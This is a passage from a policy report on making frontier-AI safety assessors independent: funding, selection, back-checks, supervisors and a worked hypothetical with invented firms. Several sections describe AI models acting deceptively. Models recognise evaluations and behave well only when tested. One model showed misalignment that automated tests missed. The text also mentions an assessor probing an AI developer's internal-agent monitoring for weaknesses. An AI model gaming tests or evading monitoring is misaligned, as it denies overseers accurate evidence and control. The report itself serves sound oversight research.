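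The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want an extra return of four to six times that because the risk is so uncertain. The developer would then pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide roughly $350 million to $500 million. Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion, so $500 million would have covered 5% of it. The proposal suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

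The bonds would need a clear definition of a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, would be faster but might cause a payout after a harmless event or miss a harmful one.

A "Catastrophic Risk Index" based on independent assessments would determine how much developers pay, with safer developers paying less. The proposal compares this index to credit ratings, and that similarity is its main weakness. If the index understated the risk, investors would lose money, but the organisation that compiled it would not. If developers chose and paid that organisation, the bonds would bring back the conflict of interest that insurance was supposed to remove. Professional investors could do their own research, but many trusted AAA ratings on mortgage securities.

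## Proposals for choosing, paying and checking AI assessors

Someone other than the developer could choose an AI assessor, pay it or repeat its work. Researchers have proposed all three since 2024, borrowing heavily from company auditing and drug regulation. These changes would give an assessor less reason to please the developer, but they wouldn't by themselves give it more access to the company.

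### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose labeling every assessment with one of four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know how much checking it involved. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What the assessor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, plus some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
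| 2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, staff interviews, records of decisions | Problems in areas it didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

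At level 1, the assessor mostly takes the company's word. It might truthfully report that a chatbot gave no useful help with cyberattacks while the company was using a more dangerous model internally. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a conclusion about the whole company that rests on one part of it. At level 2, the assessor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that customers are using the model it examined. Level 4 is for cases where the reader expects cheating, such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

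In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level 1. They recommended that level as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They didn't think levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic later that year had some features of level 2, including staff interviews and internal data, but METR studied one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

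The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as a non-profit think tank that wants to make auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, all of which could gain work if the proposals succeed. This is a reason to be cautious about the paper's case for more auditing. The levels are less suspect, since they mostly give readers reasons not to rely too much on what these organisations do now.

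### Rules for independent assessors

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's terms on access. The evaluator must at least be able to put its own questions to the model, and ideally would see the model's internals. It also needs enough time and computing power to follow up unexpected findings, and control over its methods and how it presents the results.

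Under AEF-1, an evaluator's payment must not depend on its findings, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Anyone who owns shares in the developer, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of the evaluation. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and follows the standard, says developers may not redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. It also tells readers whether any redactions affect its conclusions. The forum's founding members include SecureBio, METR and Transluce, so evaluators are largely writing these rules for themselves.

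Brundage and colleagues are more lenient about shares. They would bar lead auditors from holding them but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs, because many qualified people used to work for a developer and can't easily sell their stock. For the same reason, they would let a recent employee work on one narrow technical task during the cooling-off period but not lead the audit.

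They would also limit how much an assessor earns from one client. Other professions often become concerned when a client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An assessor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that assessors could take on other kinds of work.

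These rules reduce V and B in the earlier inequality. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that they have less effect on q, the added chance of losing the client after an adverse finding.

### Who chooses?

Developers would like to keep choosing their own assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says that outsiders can confirm a company's results, test them by a different method and supply expertise it lacks. Its members would use assessors "where appropriate", with the timing and depth they judge most useful. A developer probably knows best which specialist it needs, and it can hire one quickly. But it can also hire a lenient specialist or pick a convenient moment, so this leaves q as high as before.

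*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed alternative. A "fund administrator" that neither developers nor assessors help govern would choose the assessor. Licensed assessors would bid for each job with a plan that names the system, the question and the evidence they need. A committee would reject unqualified bids before comparing prices, then choose by rotation or competition. The developer could object that an assessor had a conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but could not pick a replacement.

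This would reduce q almost to zero as far as the developer is concerned. However, the assessor would depend on the committee for work and might try to please it instead. The committee might favour alarming reports if it feared scandals, or reassuring ones if it wanted to help the industry.

A lottery among qualified assessors would prevent that too, because nobody could reward an assessor by choosing it again. Gujarat assigned its pollution auditors this way, and the Franken amendment would have allowed it for credit ratings. But a lottery would match assessors to tasks less well, and assessors would have less reason to do good work because their next job wouldn't depend on it.

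### Who pays?

The simplest arrangement is for the audited company to pay its auditor directly, and Brundage and colleagues accept this at the two lower levels. At level 3, they would require someone else to pay. They do not recommend a particular source of funding but want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for the top companies. They compare this to what large American companies pay for financial audits. The fund would also rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

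Contributions based on capital spending would grow with the industry, but a developer that rents its computers would contribute much less than one that builds data centres, even if both train equally dangerous models. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund with its members' money. If contributions are voluntary, a company can leave after a bad report. In a fund with three equal members, the assessors would then lose a third of their income, so they would all have a reason to avoid offending any member.

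Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require AI companies to pay into a fund in advance. They cite the fees that drug companies pay towards the US government's reviews of their products. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests that neither the AI companies nor the original assessor could veto. The fund's administrator would pay assessors as they completed agreed stages of the work, and would never see their findings. Assessors would not be paid extra for finding more faults, because that could tempt them to exaggerate. This needs legislation, and no American audit law enacted so far includes such a fund.

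Philanthropy needs no legislation and already supports much of the field, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small. Grants do give an evaluator more control than free services from a developer. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. By that test, METR was somewhat dependent on OpenAI because it received free credits, even though it charged no fee.

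### Governments as evaluators

A government can pay private assessors or employ its own. Brundage and colleagues reported that UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had at most about 50 employees and Apollo Research about 20. Government staff may also have access to secret information about weapons and foreign hackers that private evaluators can't get.

Governments can also compel developers to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed draft EU rules that specify the access the European Commission may demand when it evaluates a model. This access would include the model's weights (its internal parameters), the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, whereas OpenAI's outside assessors had to negotiate for much less.

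Brundage and colleagues also worry that governments alone would lack the necessary expertise and speed. Government evaluators are not necessarily more open, either. UK AISI publishes more than its counterparts elsewhere, but still only a limited amount.

Governments can pool their efforts, but a joint report may rest on tests that only one or two of them ran, so counting each participant as a separate confirmation would overstate the evidence. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by a ten-member international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and annotated data in Kiswahili, but there is no record of them running a model. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis.

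### Who checks the assessor?

Kalkar and colleagues' reserve would pay for back-checks like those in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This raises p, the chance that someone discovers a false report. Repeating a whole assessment could double its cost, so repeating a random sample is more practical.

Several proposals add a permanent supervisor modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects company auditors in the United States. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) recommends one for the EU that would approve evaluators and audit their methods and results before and after a model's release. Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the supervisor examine some reports at random, along with high-stakes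 ones and any that drew credible complaints. An assessor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense. After a serious failure, an assessor would get no new assignments until the supervisor had reviewed its licence.

A supervisor could also measure how often assessors are right. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, which test their staff with simulated cases. For AI, simulated cases could be hidden among an assessor's normal work. For example, a developer might agree to plant a fault in a test system without telling the assessor.

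A useful record would require many such tests. Suppose one assessor finds 70% of planted faults and another finds 40%. With five faults each, the weaker assessor would do at least as well as the stronger one about a quarter of the time; with 20 each, about 3% of the time. Kalkar and colleagues would consider assessors' past performance when assigning work, but share performance trends only in anonymous form. Publishing the results by name would help readers more, and a poor record would then hurt an assessor long before any disaster.

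### What the assessor may see and say

Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments that run continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar safety work. They discuss seven design questions:

- what the assessors examine
- how they gather information
- how long they stay
- when they visit
- what terms protect each side
- what they publish
- whom they can alert to serious problems

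One option for timing is a visit without notice, which would make it harder for a developer to prepare a good impression.

There is some evidence that embedded assessors find problems ordinary testing would miss. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings it disliked, and the assessors would say whether the redactions mattered. The developer would then have to publish which recommendations it would follow. Serious disputes would go to its board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, any that remained unresolved would go to a government. However, courts may be able to demand documents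 once a company has shared them with outsiders, which could make developers less willing to show assessors anything embarrassing.

Kalkar and colleagues would also let an assessor return "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding. Without that option, an assessor that can't see important records has to either pass the developer on weak evidence or make an accusation it can't prove.

A finding of "insufficient evidence" needs consequences. If a failed assessment delays a product and this finding doesn't, a developer with damaging records will do better by withholding them. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors can. Kalkar and colleagues would let an independent arbitrator decide whether the developer had to comply, which would protect a company with a legitimate need for secrecy from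 being treated as if it were hiding damaging records.

### A year with three developers and five assessors

A hypothetical scheme with invented figures shows how these parts could work together. The developers are Alder, Birch and Cedar, and the licensed assessors are P, Q, R, S and T.

In January each developer pays 0.05% of its capital spending on AI. Alder spends $30 billion and pays $15 million, Birch spends $16 billion and pays $8 million, and Cedar spends $4 billion and pays $2 million. Of the $25 million total, the administrator sets aside $12 million for three main assessments and $3 million for back-checks. Another $5 million goes into a reserve for incidents and disputes, $3 million pays for training and better methods, and $2 million covers administration.

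In February the administrator draws lots. P's lead assessor owns shares in Alder, and Q consults for Birch, so the draw excludes those pairings, leaving 39 of the 60 possible assignments. Alder gets R, Birch gets P and Cedar gets T. Q will back-check Alder and Cedar, and S will back-check Birch.

From March to August, each assessor examines 20 claims from its developer's safety plan, such as a claim that monitoring covers every internal AI agent. Alder doesn't want to hand over some training records, so the arbitrator lets R read them on Alder's premises. Cedar can't supply several incident records because it never kept them. The assessors publish their results in September.

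| Developer | Assessor | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | R | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Birch | P | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cedar | T | 12 | 2 | 6 |

In October the administrator picks five of each developer's claims at random, and the second team examines them without seeing the first team's work. If P had wrongly accepted four of Birch's claims, the sample would have a 72% chance of including at least one of them. If P had wrongly accepted two, the chance would be 45%. S finds that Birch's monitoring misses one group of agents.

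P replies that Birch must have changed its system after the original assessment. Nobody can settle this unless Birch kept its settings and logs from that time, so the scheme must require developers to preserve them. It also needs a judge who took no part in either assessment. Of the other assessors, Q works for Birch, and R and T have a reason to be gentle with P, which might back-check either of them next year. A government institute would probably be a better judge.

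In December the judge finds that the gap was already there when P did its work. P had nothing to gain from pleasing Birch, so it probably just missed the problem. The back-check was still useful because it catches mistakes as well as bias. P has to repeat the assessment at its own expense and can't take new work until the supervisor has reviewed its licence. If the review takes too long, four assessors will have to do the work of five next year. The supervisor may therefore hesitate to suspend anyone, much as American prosecutors avoided putting KPMG on trial.

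### Are there enough assessors?

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI. If a thorough assessment took 20 people for a year and the back-check took another five, assessing ten developers would require 250 people, which could be most of the field.

Specialisation shrinks the pool further. Apollo Research mainly studies deception and SecureBio studies biological risks, so choosing between them by lot would often send the wrong experts. Kalkar and colleagues would license each assessor only for particular kinds of work. Licensing should improve the reports, but a lottery is impossible when only one organisation qualifies for a task. Strict rules on shareholdings and past employment exclude more people.

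Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. Until there are more assessors, an administrator could appoint specialists for the main assessments and pick only the back-checkers at random. Back-checking would need fewer people and could focus on narrower questions.

### More assessors, more secrets

Rotation and back-checks both increase the number of outsiders who know a developer's secrets. An assessor may also work at one developer this year and at a competitor the next. Developers can reasonably object that even a careful assessor will remember useful ideas from one job while doing the next.

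Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors work on a company's premises or on devices it controls, and that only a few team members see the most sensitive material. Software can also let an outsider run tests on a system without either side revealing its confidential data. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. If the developer designs these access restrictions, it could keep the same evidence from both the first assessor and the back-checker.

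### When the model recognises the test

A second test of an AI model may be much less informative than a second measurement of a factory's pollution was in Gujarat, where it was good evidence of whether the first was accurate. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, two honest teams can reach the same wrong conclusion.

Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model, which at first mentioned in 2% of cases that it might be under evaluation. The figure rose to more than 20% during one stage of training. They also describe an Anthropic model called "Hacker-Opus", which was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. But Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in it.

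One proposal is for assessors to also examine versions of a model saved during training, when bad behaviour may be easier to see, and records of what the model does in real use. Few assessors get this access today. A back-checker should also use different methods from the first team where it can, since agreement between two teams that ran the same test is weak evidence of how the model behaves outside that test.

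### Political pressure

A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's business, but politicians set its budget and can replace its leaders. Those politicians may want good news about a domestic company or bad news about a foreign one.

A government can also change what its evaluators work on without altering any report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it dropped "safety" from its name even though the risks had not become smaller. It now says it has refocused on the science of evaluation, to build trust and support "confident adoption" of AI. The change does not show that anyone altered a finding, and better measurement could make assessments more reliable.

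Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove board members of the body that supervises auditors, so that no single government controlled it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it might be wise to keep such a body outside government, partly to avoid limits on salaries. Being outside government offers only partial protection. Members of Congress proposed abolishing the PCAOB even though it is a private non-profit organisation funded by fees.

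### What would count as a wrong report?

An AI model's safety has no true figure, unlike a factory's pollution. UK AISI reports that when government institutes discussed evaluation methods, participants noted that evaluations do not always measure risk. In July 2026 the international network published guidance for outside evaluators, but it covers only automated tests, leaving out AI agents and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

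Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the questions that assessors can already answer reliably from those for which no one has a proven method, and requiring assessors to say when a question has no proven method. In the invented scheme, S could check the logs to see whether Birch monitored all its agents, but could not determine from any log whether the monitoring was good enough to make Birch's next model safe to release.

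Two competent teams could disagree after seeing the same evidence. If a supervisor punished the more optimistic team, assessors would learn to give the supervisor's opinion instead of their own. The supervisor could still punish a team that ignored evidence, hid its doubts or reached a conclusion its own results contradicted.
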